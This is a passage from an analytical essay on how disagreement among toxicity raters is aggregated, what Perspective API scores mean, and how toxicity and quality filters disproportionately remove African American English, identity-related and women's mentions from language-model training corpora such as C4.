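In the simplest version, each rater's vote multiplies the odds of the answer they choose by q / (1 − q), where q is the rater's estimated accuracy. Suppose the method estimates that members of group A are 90% accurate and that members of group B, who have disagreed with the consensus more often, are 70% accurate. Two raters from B call the insult toxic and one from A calls it harmless. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the insult is toxic are (0.7 / 0.3)² ÷ (0.9 / 0.1), or about 0.6, a probability of 38%. The weighted vote therefore labels the insult harmless, although a simple majority vote would have labelled it toxic.

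The method works well against people who click at random, since their answers carry little information. But it measures a rater's accuracy by their agreement with the other raters. When a minority understands a text better than the majority does, or holds a different standard, the model cannot represent this and treats it as error. Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy. The assumption of one true label does more harm here than the weighting, which a builder could also use to count group B more heavily.

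#### Adjudication and discarding

An adjudicator is an extra person who decides the cases that the first raters could not. The 27 datasets that brought in outside raters used some form of adjudication. It can replace a panel chosen by chance with an expert, but it also leaves the decision to one person. An adjudicator from group A would have a 20% chance of calling the insult toxic, and one from group B would have a 90% chance.

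Meetings let raters hear one another's reasons before they settle on a label. Wang and colleagues consider meetings more robust than voting, and underused. The ToxiREX raters used discussion to separate mistakes from valid alternative readings. Munir and colleagues cite research on conflict zones in which disagreement about hate speech reached 71% and only discussion among local experts could resolve it. However, meetings are slow, and a confident or senior participant may pressure the others into agreeing.

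Builders can also discard disputed texts. Before using the Civil Comments data to make language models less toxic, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, removed every comment that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic. This rule would remove both invented texts. Weighting the groups equally would put the dialect remark at 30%, so the rule would still remove it, but would put the insult at 55%, so the rule would keep it.

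The band is lopsided because it excludes a comment that 40% of raters call toxic but keeps one that 60% call toxic, although raters are equally divided over both. Removing disputed texts also makes the dataset look more reliable than it is, because raters appear to agree on the texts that remain. The scorer must still rate disputed texts from the web, even though its training data included few examples of them.

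#### Comparing texts with each other

For its competition *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, Jigsaw tried to avoid yes-or-no judgments by showing expert raters pairs of comments and asking which was more toxic. In the competition's description, Jigsaw acknowledges that majority voting "discards meaningful information", since each person may have their own bar for toxicity. Raters agree much more when one comment is obviously worse, but they often pick at random when both are harmless.

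Asking raters to compare two texts removes disagreement about how bad a text must be to count as toxic, but the result still depends on who is in the pool. Suppose each rater picks the text they consider toxic, and tosses a coin if they would call both texts toxic or neither. In the 80:20 pool, 54% would pick the dialect remark as more toxic than the insult. If the groups were weighted equally, about 38% would.

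### When toxicity has two conditions

Under Perspective's public definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This creates a problem that would remain even if every rater were careful and the pool perfectly balanced. Suppose three raters judge a comment on each condition, and each applies the definition correctly.

| | Is it rude? | Is it likely to make people leave? | Is it toxic? |
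|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second rater | Yes | No | No |
| Third rater | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority finds the comment rude, and a majority thinks it likely to drive people away, so by the definition it should be toxic. Yet two of the three raters say it is not toxic, and each rater's answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule, majority voting included, can accept every combination of individually consistent judgments, treat all the people alike, treat all the connected questions alike, and still guarantee a consistent collective result.

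A dataset builder therefore has to choose between two reasonable procedures that can label the same comment differently, even with the same raters. Asking about each condition separately and applying the definition to the majority answers would label this comment toxic, while asking only the final question would label it non-toxic.

The second condition in the instructions to Perspective's raters, as Rieder and Skop quote them, is "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". With "or" instead of "and", all three raters in the table would call the comment toxic, raising the share of "toxic" answers from one third to 100%.

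The dilemma also arises when the conditions are joined by "or". If one rater finds a comment only rude, another finds it only likely to drive people away, and a third finds it neither, two of the three will call it toxic even though a majority rejects each condition. Perspective's raters gave an overall answer on a scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic", so each rater combined the conditions before answering. Their answers don't show which condition they had in mind.

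### What classifiers learn from disputed labels

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested what happens when a classifier learns from labels that raters disagreed on. It used HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers were not unanimous on 48.7% of the training posts.

The researchers examined the 950 disputed posts in the test set, the data kept aside for checking the classifiers. On 405 of them (42.6%), the raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive", and nobody chose "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues present this as a strong concentration of disagreement at one boundary. The concentration is milder than it sounds, because an even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would put about a third of the disputes at each boundary.

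Disagreement also depended on the label. Raters were divided on 67.9% of the posts labelled offensive, 50.5% of those labelled hate speech and 35.5% of those labelled normal. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. But "offensive" sits between the other two labels, so a rater can depart from it in either direction. It would therefore attract extra disagreement even if raters differed only slightly in how strict they were.

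The remaining 545 disputed posts had at least one "normal" answer. These matter more for training-data filters, since a filter that removes both hateful and offensive text does not need to tell the two apart.

#### Three ways of training the classifier

The researchers trained three classifiers, all based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from soft labels, in which a two-to-one split became 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged those outputs to make a prediction.

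| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on splits between hate speech and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on splits between hate speech and offensive | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

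Confidence here is the probability that a classifier assigns to its own answer. The classifier trained on majority labels had fairly high confidence even when it was wrong about posts that had divided the raters. Confidence was lower for the soft-label version and lowest for the version with separate outputs. All three were about 69% accurate overall, but the accuracy of each differed by at least 22 percentage points between unanimous and disputed posts.

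Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can recover what majority voting discards, so the problem has to be fixed earlier, when people label the data. The accuracy figures do not fully support this. "Accuracy" means agreement with the majority label, so a classifier that gave the minority's answer would be marked wrong. When three raters split two to one, a rater chosen at random from the three would match the majority label only 67% of the time. A classifier that scores 58% on these posts does somewhat worse than that, but it could not sensibly be expected to score 100%.

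The drop in confidence is better evidence about soft labels and separate outputs, and it favours them. The researchers acknowledge that averaging the 106 outputs also combined the raters' judgments again at the last step. They did not test jury learning, which lets a developer choose whose predicted answers count.

According to the text of the study, roughly 70% of the predictions on disputed posts matched the majority, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 55% to 58% on the same posts. About 30% matched the outvoted rater, so going by the accuracy figure, about one in eight matched none of the three raters.

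#### Evidence from the highlighted words

The highlighting offers a rare check on whether raters disagree because of carelessness. If two raters chose different labels because one had misread or skimmed the post, they should often have highlighted different words. For each pair of raters, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The result, called Jaccard similarity, is 1 if both raters highlighted exactly the same words and 0 if they had none in common.

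They applied this to the splits between "hate speech" and "offensive". Among pairs who chose different labels, 73.1% had a similarity of at least 0.3, and 58.2% had at least 0.5. A visible cluster of pairs highlighted identical words but still disagreed about the label. The average similarity was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, a difference well within chance.

So most of these raters were looking at the same words but drawing different conclusions. That suggests a difference in standards more than inattention. It is weaker evidence against misunderstanding, because two people may both highlight a slur when only one realises that the writer is using it about themselves. A short post with one striking word would also produce a high overlap almost automatically, even from a rater in a hurry.

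The check also leaves out disputes over whether a post is normal, the ones a toxicity filter would have to settle. With three raters per post and no information about who they were, as the researchers say, a two-to-one split could still come from one rater misreading the post.

They suggest replacing the separate categories with a scale of harm from 1 to 5, and predict that this would reduce disagreement at the boundary. It may not, because raters in Kumar and colleagues' study used a five-point scale and still seldom agreed, though the comments had been chosen to divide people. The researchers proposing the scale also want people from the targeted communities to rate such posts, with fair pay, warnings and mental-health support, because the work exposes them to abuse aimed at them.

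### When a cut-off acts as a voting rule

Once a scorer has learned from the labels, the developer uses a cut-off to determine which new texts to remove. If the labels record the share of raters who called each text toxic, and the scorer predicts those shares accurately, the cut-off is the minimum share of raters needed to remove a text. A cut-off of 0.5 removes a text if at least half of the raters would call it toxic, and a cut-off of 0.9 requires nine in ten. At 0.05, one rater in twenty is enough, even if the other nineteen find the text harmless.

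Welbl and colleagues used low cut-offs when they filtered Google's C4 corpus with Perspective at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 to see how this changed the resulting language models. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or higher, but the 0.05 cut-off removed 78% of the corpus. If a score were the share of readers who would find a document toxic, at least one reader in twenty would find most ordinary web pages toxic, which is hard to believe.

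The comparison with a vote fails in several situations, one of which depends on how the labels are made. Suppose a scorer learns from the majority votes of three-person panels and perfectly predicts the chance that a panel will call a text toxic. It will give the dialect remark a score of 0.38 and the insult 0.27, so a cut-off of 0.4 keeps both. With labels that record shares, the same cut-off removed the dialect remark. Two developers could therefore use the same raters, texts and cut-off and still filter differently, because their labels combine the ratings differently.

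A score of 0.4 can mean that 40% of people would object to the text, or it can reflect the scorer's uncertainty. In the second case, the scorer cannot distinguish texts that everyone calls toxic from texts that no one does, and 40% of the texts that look like this one are of the first kind. A calibrated scorer can give 0.4 in either case, because calibration only requires that raters call the texts with that score toxic 40% of the time on average. Even with a calibrated scorer, the cut-off is therefore a quota only on average, and the share of raters who object to an individual text may be far from its score.

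Calibration can also fail when a scorer is used on a different kind of text. A scorer that accurately predicts reactions to newspaper comments may be far off on forum posts, recipes or legal documents, and most of the web is not comments.

### What Perspective's score measures

Whether a Perspective cut-off can count as a vote depends on what the score means, and researchers disagree about that. Welbl and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated and intended to reflect the probability that a text is toxic, so a higher score means only that toxicity is more probable. Hartmann and colleagues reject any such reading and write that the score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among raters.

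Jigsaw's documentation mostly supports interpreting a score as the share of people who would find a comment toxic. An archived home page for Perspective API describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. The copy of the documentation on the ModsysML site also explains a score as a number of people out of ten, but it describes comments with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 as ones "about which the model is uncertain". A score of 0.5 could therefore be either a definite prediction that people will be evenly split or a sign that the model is uncertain.

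The idea that a score represents a share of people has spread beyond Perspective. On GitHub, someone quoted Jigsaw's explanation and asked whether scores from the models made by Unitary, the company behind Detoxify, worked the same way. The reply was that they were similar probability scores and 0.7 sounded like a good starting point for a cut-off.

#### The effect of normalising the scores

Jigsaw's labels record shares of raters, but the difficulty comes from later normalising the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, report that Jigsaw used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, though the full details are unpublished. As they understand it, Jigsaw mainly wanted 0.8 to remain a useful cut-off for moderators whenever it updated the model. That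 aim is sensible, but it does not require the score to match a share of readers.

A balanced collection makes toxicity look much more common than it is in most places. Suppose that a score s is the correct probability of toxicity in the balanced collection, and that a developer applies it to a corpus in which a fraction r of texts is toxic. If toxic and non-toxic texts otherwise look the same in both, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a text with that score is toxic:

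odds = s / (1 − s) × r / (1 − r)

If a text scores 0.8 and 5% of texts in the corpus are toxic, the odds that the text is toxic are 4 × 0.053, or 0.21, which is a probability of about 17%. If only 1% of texts are toxic, the probability is about 4%. The score still ranks texts in the same order, but it no longer equals the probability that a text in that corpus is toxic.

#### Checking the scores against people

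Vidgen and colleagues checked Perspective's scores against human judgments of real tweets. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 UK general election, and chose 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores, 1,000 in total. Five trained raters judged every tweet using Perspective's definition of toxicity. If a tweet scored about 0.7, the chance that most of the five would call it toxic was only about 20%.

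This result fits the arithmetic above, which would give about 20% if a tenth of the tweets were toxic, but other explanations are possible. The raters had spent at least six weeks labelling hateful posts on earlier projects, which may have made them less sensitive to ordinary rudeness. They also disagreed a great deal, with the strictest calling 103 of the 1,000 tweets toxic and the most lenient only 12. But even the strictest rater called tweets toxic less often than the scores implied.

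The scores did put the tweets in a sensible order. Given one tweet that most raters called toxic and one that they did not, Perspective scores the toxic one higher about 90% of the time. Welbl and colleagues also found that people were more likely to call a language model's output toxic when its score was higher. These findings support the ranking, but they don't show that the scores are calibrated, which would require them to match how often people call the text toxic.

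On this evidence, Hartmann and colleagues are right that a Perspective score cannot be read as the share of readers who would object to a text from an arbitrary corpus, and Jigsaw's explanation of the scores is misleading. A low cut-off still removes texts that few people object to, but the score alone does not show how few. This helps make sense of Jigsaw's advice to use 0.9 or higher when filtering data, and of its statement in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* that it concentrates on reducing false positives at the high cut-offs most users choose. Researchers who filter at 0.05 or 0.1 are relying on a part of the scale that Jigsaw has focused on less.

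A small change in the cut-off can greatly change the result when there are few texts. Ivan Lewis, one of the election candidates, received about 3,700 tweets. Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7 raised the number counted as abusive from two to ten.

Developers can find out what a score means for their own corpus by having people rate a small sample of it. Vidgen and colleagues recommend scoring the corpus, sampling texts evenly across the range of scores, asking people to rate the sample, and fitting a curve that converts each score into the probability that people would call a text toxic. On tweets not used to fit the curve, this cut the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.25, the same as always guessing 50%, to 0.06. About 1,000 rated tweets were enough for most of the benefit.

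However, the corrected scores still depend on who gave the new ratings and how those ratings were combined. The five raters were all between 18 and 30, university-educated and from European countries, and the researchers combined their answers by majority vote.

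## Which texts toxicity filters remove

Raters have seen almost none of the text that a toxicity filter scores, so what the filter removes depends on how its scorer generalizes from their judgments.

### How a scorer judges new text

A scorer learns which surface cues, such as particular words or spellings, tended to come with a "toxic" label in its training data, and it gives a higher score to any new text that has them. It does not apply the definition of toxicity that its raters read, and the cues can appear in a text whatever its writer meant.

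Swear words are an especially strong cue for toxicity classifiers. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them labeled toxic. Containing a swear word had a correlation of 0.67 with the toxic label. A classifier trained on these tweets agreed with the labels on 94% of the test tweets, but it also flagged 65% of the tweets with swearing that raters had considered harmless. A version trained to rely less on swear words flagged only 44% of those tweets, but its overall accuracy fell to 90% because swearing does help predict the label.

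The same study gives examples of Perspective flagging harmless text and missing toxic text. Perspective flagged "I identify as a black gay woman" but not "I identify as a straight white man". It also failed to flag a sentence that called Adolf Hitler a great person but contained no swearing.

### Biased ratings and biased samples

A scorer can learn a misleading cue because its raters made mistakes (rating bias) or because the texts they rated were unrepresentative (sampling bias).

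Dialect is the main example of rating bias. In a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, people were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they were told it was probably written in African American English (AAE). Raters for most toxicity datasets don't get this information. If enough of them mistake harmless AAE for abuse, the scorer learns to treat AAE spellings and grammar as signs of toxicity, which can raise the score of every page written in the dialect.

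Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the labels by having the language model GPT-3 translate AAE tweets into the variety of English associated with white Americans. If a classifier found the translation harmless, they changed the tweet's label to "non-toxic". A classifier trained on the corrected labels linked AAE with toxicity less strongly. This worked better than methods that left the labels alone and tried to remove the bias during training, which suggests the labels were part of the problem. But a translation can soften a real insult, so some of the new labels may be wrong.

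Sampling bias can mislead a scorer even if every label is correct. People often mention gay men online to insult them. If most of the comments containing "gay" in a dataset are abusive, the scorer learns to treat the word as a sign of abuse. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received toxic scores because they named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw published this failure and then ran a public competition to find remedies, which few commercial providers would do.

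*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) measured the imbalance in the Civil Comments data, using 405,130 comments that raters had checked for mentions of identities such as "black" or "Christian". Of the comments that mentioned an identity, 14.9% were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. A scorer with no other information would be right, on average, to give comments that mention an identity about twice the score of those that don't, but the average is a poor guide to a particular comment. For example, "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" mentions an identity, and no rater called it toxic.

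The researchers then trained several classifiers on these comments. A typical one wrongly flagged 3% of the comments that mentioned an identity and 1% of the others. It reportedly missed 8% of the toxic comments about identities and 3% of the other toxic comments. Those miss rates are too low to be correct, because the same classifier ranked toxic comments above harmless ones only 76% of the time. They are probably shares of all comments, not just toxic ones. If so, most of the gap in misses arises because there were more toxic comments about identities to miss. The gap in wrongly flagged comments remains under either reading.

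Adding harmless examples is the obvious remedy for sampling bias. Jigsaw added Wikipedia text that it assumed was non-toxic, so that identity terms would appear in more ordinary sentences. Reichert and colleagues rebalanced their data to contain equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, with and without identities. Before rebalancing, the false-alarm rate for comments about identities was three times the rate for other comments, and afterward it was less than twice. However, both rates rose, to 11% and 6%, because half of the training comments were now toxic and the classifier flagged more of everything. It flagged nearly four times as many harmless comments about identities as before.

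Hartmann and colleagues list three possible reasons why Perspective overuses the "toxic" label on dialect: who the raters were, what instructions they followed, and which texts they saw. Jigsaw has not documented these well enough for outsiders to determine how much each contributes to Perspective's scores.

### Insults and identities from other countries

A scorer also can't recognise an insult unless its training data included that insult or something like it. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) tested Perspective on pairs of sentences with examples relevant to India. A common Hindi insult followed by "let it go!" scored 0.10, while the same sentence with the equivalent English insult scored 0.97. Because the rest of each sentence was in English, a filter for English text would probably let both through to the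 toxicity scorer.

Harmless words could also get high toxicity scores. "You are a Tamilian!", meaning someone from the Tamil community, scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. A cut-off of 0.7 would remove the sentence about Tamils but keep the Hindi insult. A cut-off of 0.9 would keep both and remove only the English insult.

To look for such errors more systematically, the researchers collected 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they identified words that were unusually common in tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. They then took 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and replaced "person" with the nouns and names among those words. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores of fairly neutral sentences, while some Indian political slurs had little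 effect.

The researchers also asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. Raters in India found the group of words that included "muslim" no more offensive than words that hardly changed the score. Raters in Nigeria found the corresponding group, which included "junkie" and "maggot" as well as "feminist", somewhat more offensive than the words with little effect, so the scorer's higher scores were partly justified there.

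Scores can also differ between languages. *Toxic Bias* (2023) compared tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland with tweets from other EU countries. The median Perspective score was 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and about 0.023 elsewhere, so a cut-off of 0.05 would remove more than half of the first group and less than half of the second. The gap could reflect real differences in toxicity, but Hartmann and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Perspective scores German text higher than comparable text in other languages.

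### How retraining changed the scores

The same text can also receive different scores at different times. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) compared RealToxicityPrompts scores from before September 2020 with new scores from February 2023. They reported that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, though their own counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, imply 46%.

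The change was larger near the top of the scale. The dataset's creators had taken about 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 in each quarter of Perspective's range. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them, only 5,228 still scored 0.75 or more. A filter with that cut-off would have removed about 25% of the sentences in 2020 but 5% in 2023, although no one had asked raters to reconsider them.

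Comparisons between language models also changed. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to score the output of 37 models, some of them only months earlier. Rescoring the same output changed the toxicity figures of 13 models and the rank of 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce all of them. The researchers found no announcement that explained shifts this large.

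Lower scores may be an improvement, since Jigsaw knew that Perspective flagged too much harmless text about identities. But without a record of the changes, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from correcting those errors. Findings about Perspective therefore apply to the version the researchers tested, and the examples from 2018 and 2021 might have scored differently later.

### C4's word list

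A word list is the simplest kind of filter based on surface cues. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Dodge, Sap and colleagues, examined the pages that C4's word list had removed and found that the list disproportionately removed text from and about minorities, including text in African American English and text discussing LGBTQ+ identities.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, provide counts that show the size of the effect for AAE. They ran a dialect classifier on C4 with and without its word list:

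| | All documents | Documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 447,032 |
| With the word list | 365 million | 280,604 |
| Share removed by the list | about 8% | 37% |

The word list removed documents labelled AAE at almost five times the overall rate. It also changed which AAE features were common in the remaining documents. The absence of the verb "to be", as in "he running", was the most frequently detected AAE feature without the list but was much rarer with it. Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may therefore affect speakers differently by region and class.

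The list did remove some of the text it was meant to remove. Deas and colleagues asked AAE speakers to judge texts from both versions, and they found more inappropriate and stereotyped material in the version made without the list. But they still considered 29% of the AAE texts in the version made with the list inappropriate for a language model to generate, and 25% stereotyping or harmful. Many of these texts contained listed words with altered spellings or asterisks, which the list did not catch.

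### AAE in twelve training corpora

Deas and colleagues used the same classifier to estimate how much AAE there is in 12 public corpora.

| Corpus | Share of documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino-mix | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
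| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The figures for RedPajama-v2, Olmo-mix, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline are estimates from samples. The study's document counts imply shares of 0.39% for RedPajama-v2 and 0.13% for Olmo-mix, which are larger than the percentages it reports. The study does not explain the difference. AAE is rare in both sets of figures.

The researchers conclude that AAE is underrepresented compared with the US population. That comparison cannot show how much AAE the filters removed. Many AAE speakers use another variety when they write for the web, and much of any web corpus is text such as product pages and news reports. RedPajama-v2 is relatively lightly filtered, yet AAE makes up well under 1% of its documents, so most of the shortage probably comes from where the text was collected. Deas and colleagues also think sources may matter more than filters. For example,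 transcripts of everyday AAE conversation are rarely available online.

Filters can still make the shortage worse. The researchers tested 16 of them on documents from RedPajama-v2, comparing those labelled AAE with those labelled White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAE documents scores that, on average, made removal more likely. Most of the 16 were quality or language filters. The only toxicity classifier, the Jigsaw-trained one used for Dolma, was among the 13.

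Average scores do not show how many documents each filter would remove, because that depends on the cut-off. If nearly all the documents in both groups score well above it, a difference in the averages has little effect on how many are removed. The two groups may also have differed in more than dialect. When the researchers compared kinds of AAE text, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of conversation higher than both tweets and hip hop lyrics, and 12 scored tweets higher than lyrics. On most of the filters, a set of AAE documents with many lyrics would therefore score worse than a set of interviews, even though both are in the same dialect.

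### How reliable are the dialect labels?

All these counts depend on a classifier that recognises AAE from text. Its creators trained it on 60 million tweets, whose dialect they had estimated from location data. Web pages are often much longer than tweets and written for other purposes, so the classifier may be less accurate on them.

To check the classifier's labels, Deas and colleagues had three AAE speakers with experience in linguistics or language technology read 1,054 texts from C4. The raters found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier had given a 50% to 60% probability of being AAE. That share fell to 31% for probabilities between 80% and 90%, and to 23% above 90%, when it should have risen. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms or the names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. Others were in other language varieties, including Hawaiian Creole.

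Weighting these results by the number of documents in each range gives an overall share of about 42%. That share covers only the documents with a probability of at least 50%, roughly a fifth of the 280,604 that the classifier labelled AAE in filtered C4. The raters did not check the rest. The classifier also misses some AAE, so the true total could be lower or higher than 280,604.

The raters thought that about half of the texts in which they found AAE features were probably not written by native AAE speakers. Most of these texts appeared to be machine-generated, and some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. A model can therefore learn very little about how AAE speakers write from some of the "AAE" in a corpus.

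This weakens the comparison of the 16 filters in particular. It used documents with an AAE probability of at least 80%, the range in which the raters confirmed less than a third of the C4 texts. If RedPajama-v2 has similar errors, many of its "AAE" documents were keyword lists, and a quality filter would have been right to remove them. The same objection applies to the word-list result, but Deas and colleagues also used a separate program that detects grammatical features. The word list reduced the frequency of all 17 AAE features the program detects, which would be surprising if the list had mostly removed keyword spam.

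Zhou and colleagues used the same dialect classifier on tweets, the kind of text it was built for. Its weaknesses on web pages therefore give little reason to doubt their finding that toxicity scorers treat AAE as a sign of toxicity.

### AAE speakers' own judgments

The three raters agreed fairly well on whether a text contained AAE, with an average kappa of 0.75 after the researchers merged the four-point scale into two categories. They hardly agreed on whether it would be appropriate for a language model to generate the text (0.19), and not at all on whether the text was stereotyping or harmful (−0.02). The researchers deliberately defined these terms loosely to elicit personal views.

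Those low values are based on only about 14 texts per pair of raters on average, so either could easily be wrong by several tenths. They are too uncertain to show that AAE speakers in general disagree this much. But they are a reason not to treat the 29% and 25% figures as the view of AAE speakers, since another three raters could have produced quite different figures.

The study also assumes that text a model should not generate is unsuitable for training it, but a model may need to understand language that users do not want it to produce. Deas and colleagues mention research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English. Those users would still benefit from a chatbot that understood AAE.

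### Mentions of men and women

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and tested how seven filters affect mentions of named people. In the survey, they found only one project, Dolma, whose developers had assessed their toxicity classifier across English dialects. For ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no description of how the developers filtered out harmful text, though the developers may have done so without reporting it.

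The researchers took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl and matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people. They grouped these people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that a filter removed.

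| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's Jigsaw-trained classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, cut-off 0.8 | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
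| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Perspective removed very little, and at almost the same rate for all four groups. The higher rate for Western women amounts to four or five extra mentions out of about 22,000 in an average sample. Dolma's classifier was trained on Jigsaw's public data, yet it removed mentions of women at two to three times the rate of mentions of men. Evidently, classifiers trained on ratings from the same company can still produce different results. The cut-offs also differed, and part of the contrast may come from how readily each classifier flags any text.

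The toxicity classifiers also flagged different sentences. Profanity-check, an open-source classifier used for The Pile, flagged 90% of the 459 sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 36% of the 2,649 that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer who switched between profanity-check and Dolma's classifier would remove a largely different set of texts, even if the total stayed about the same.

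Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Their table supports this with two exceptions. The Hatebase list removed a slightly larger share of mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women, and Perspective removed mentions of post-colonial women and men at the same rate.

Occupation helps explain the gap. Among Western women, pornographic actors accounted for more of the removed mentions than any other occupation, although they were not among the most common occupations before filtering. C4's list consists largely of sexual words, so it removes sentences about these women because of their subject. The Hatebase list makes a different kind of error, matching phrases that would be harmless in an ordinary biography. Its five most frequent matches include "married to" and "of white".

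The quality filters had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. They removed a higher share of mentions of men than of women, and the filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed at least a third of every group's mentions. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. C4's word list would reduce this to 21.2%, and the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%.

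The researchers give the quality results less weight because quality filters leave most harmful sentences in place, so the removal of men is not a side effect of detecting harm. This is a fair point about what causes the removals, but the cause is irrelevant to the make-up of the finished corpus. In a corpus that went through both kinds of filter, the quality filter would affect the balance between men and women much more than the toxicity filter would.

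These rates may understate how much C4's filter removes. The test removed one sentence for a listed word, but C4's filter deletes the entire page, including any mentions of other people.

### Text about a group and text by a group

The benchmark that found nearly equal removal rates for Perspective counted mentions of people well known enough to be in a database, and it did not examine who had written the sentences or in what dialect. Its results therefore do not contradict the evidence that Perspective flags AAE and discussions of LGBTQ+ identities too often.

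A filter can treat text about a group differently from text by its members. For example, it could keep every news report about a Black politician, which may be written by a white author in White Mainstream English, while deleting a post about dinner plans that is written in African American English and mentions no group. An audit of names would not detect this. A filter that reacted to identity terms could instead keep the post and remove a sociologist's article about racism. "I am a gay man" belongs to both categories, since the writer names his own identity.

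Dialect is also only a rough guide to an author's race. Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier trained to rely less on dialect still flagged tweets by Black authors more often than tweets by white authors. The classifier must have been using other cues, such as topics or vocabulary, that a dialect detector would miss.

The loss of text about a group is harder to interpret than the loss of text written by that group. Much of what people write about women or Muslims online is abuse, so a filter that works as intended will reduce the number of mentions. A filter that mistakenly deletes a biography for the words "married to" also reduces that number. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not have people rate the removed sentences, so their removal rates include both correct and mistaken removals.

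## When reference texts or language models replace human raters

Developers can build a scorer without human raters. They can choose writing to treat as good and train a classifier to recognise similar text, or they can have a language model rate sample pages against written instructions. Developers have used both methods mainly to judge quality, but language models now rate toxicity too.

### The GPT-3 quality filter

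OpenAI trained GPT-3's quality filter on good and bad examples. The good examples were Wikipedia articles, books, and web pages that popular Reddit posts had linked to, and the bad ones were random pages from Common Crawl. Each text was labeled by its source, regardless of its own quality. The filter scored a new page by estimating the probability that it came from the good group. OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores, so a low-scoring page was less likely to enter the training data but could still be included.

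The filter reproduces the choices of Wikipedia's editors, book publishers, and Reddit users, none of whom were trying to judge training data. Links shared on Reddit needed only three upvotes to qualify. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. They also found that 1% of the websites in OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the Reddit collection, supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and the Guardian supplying the most.

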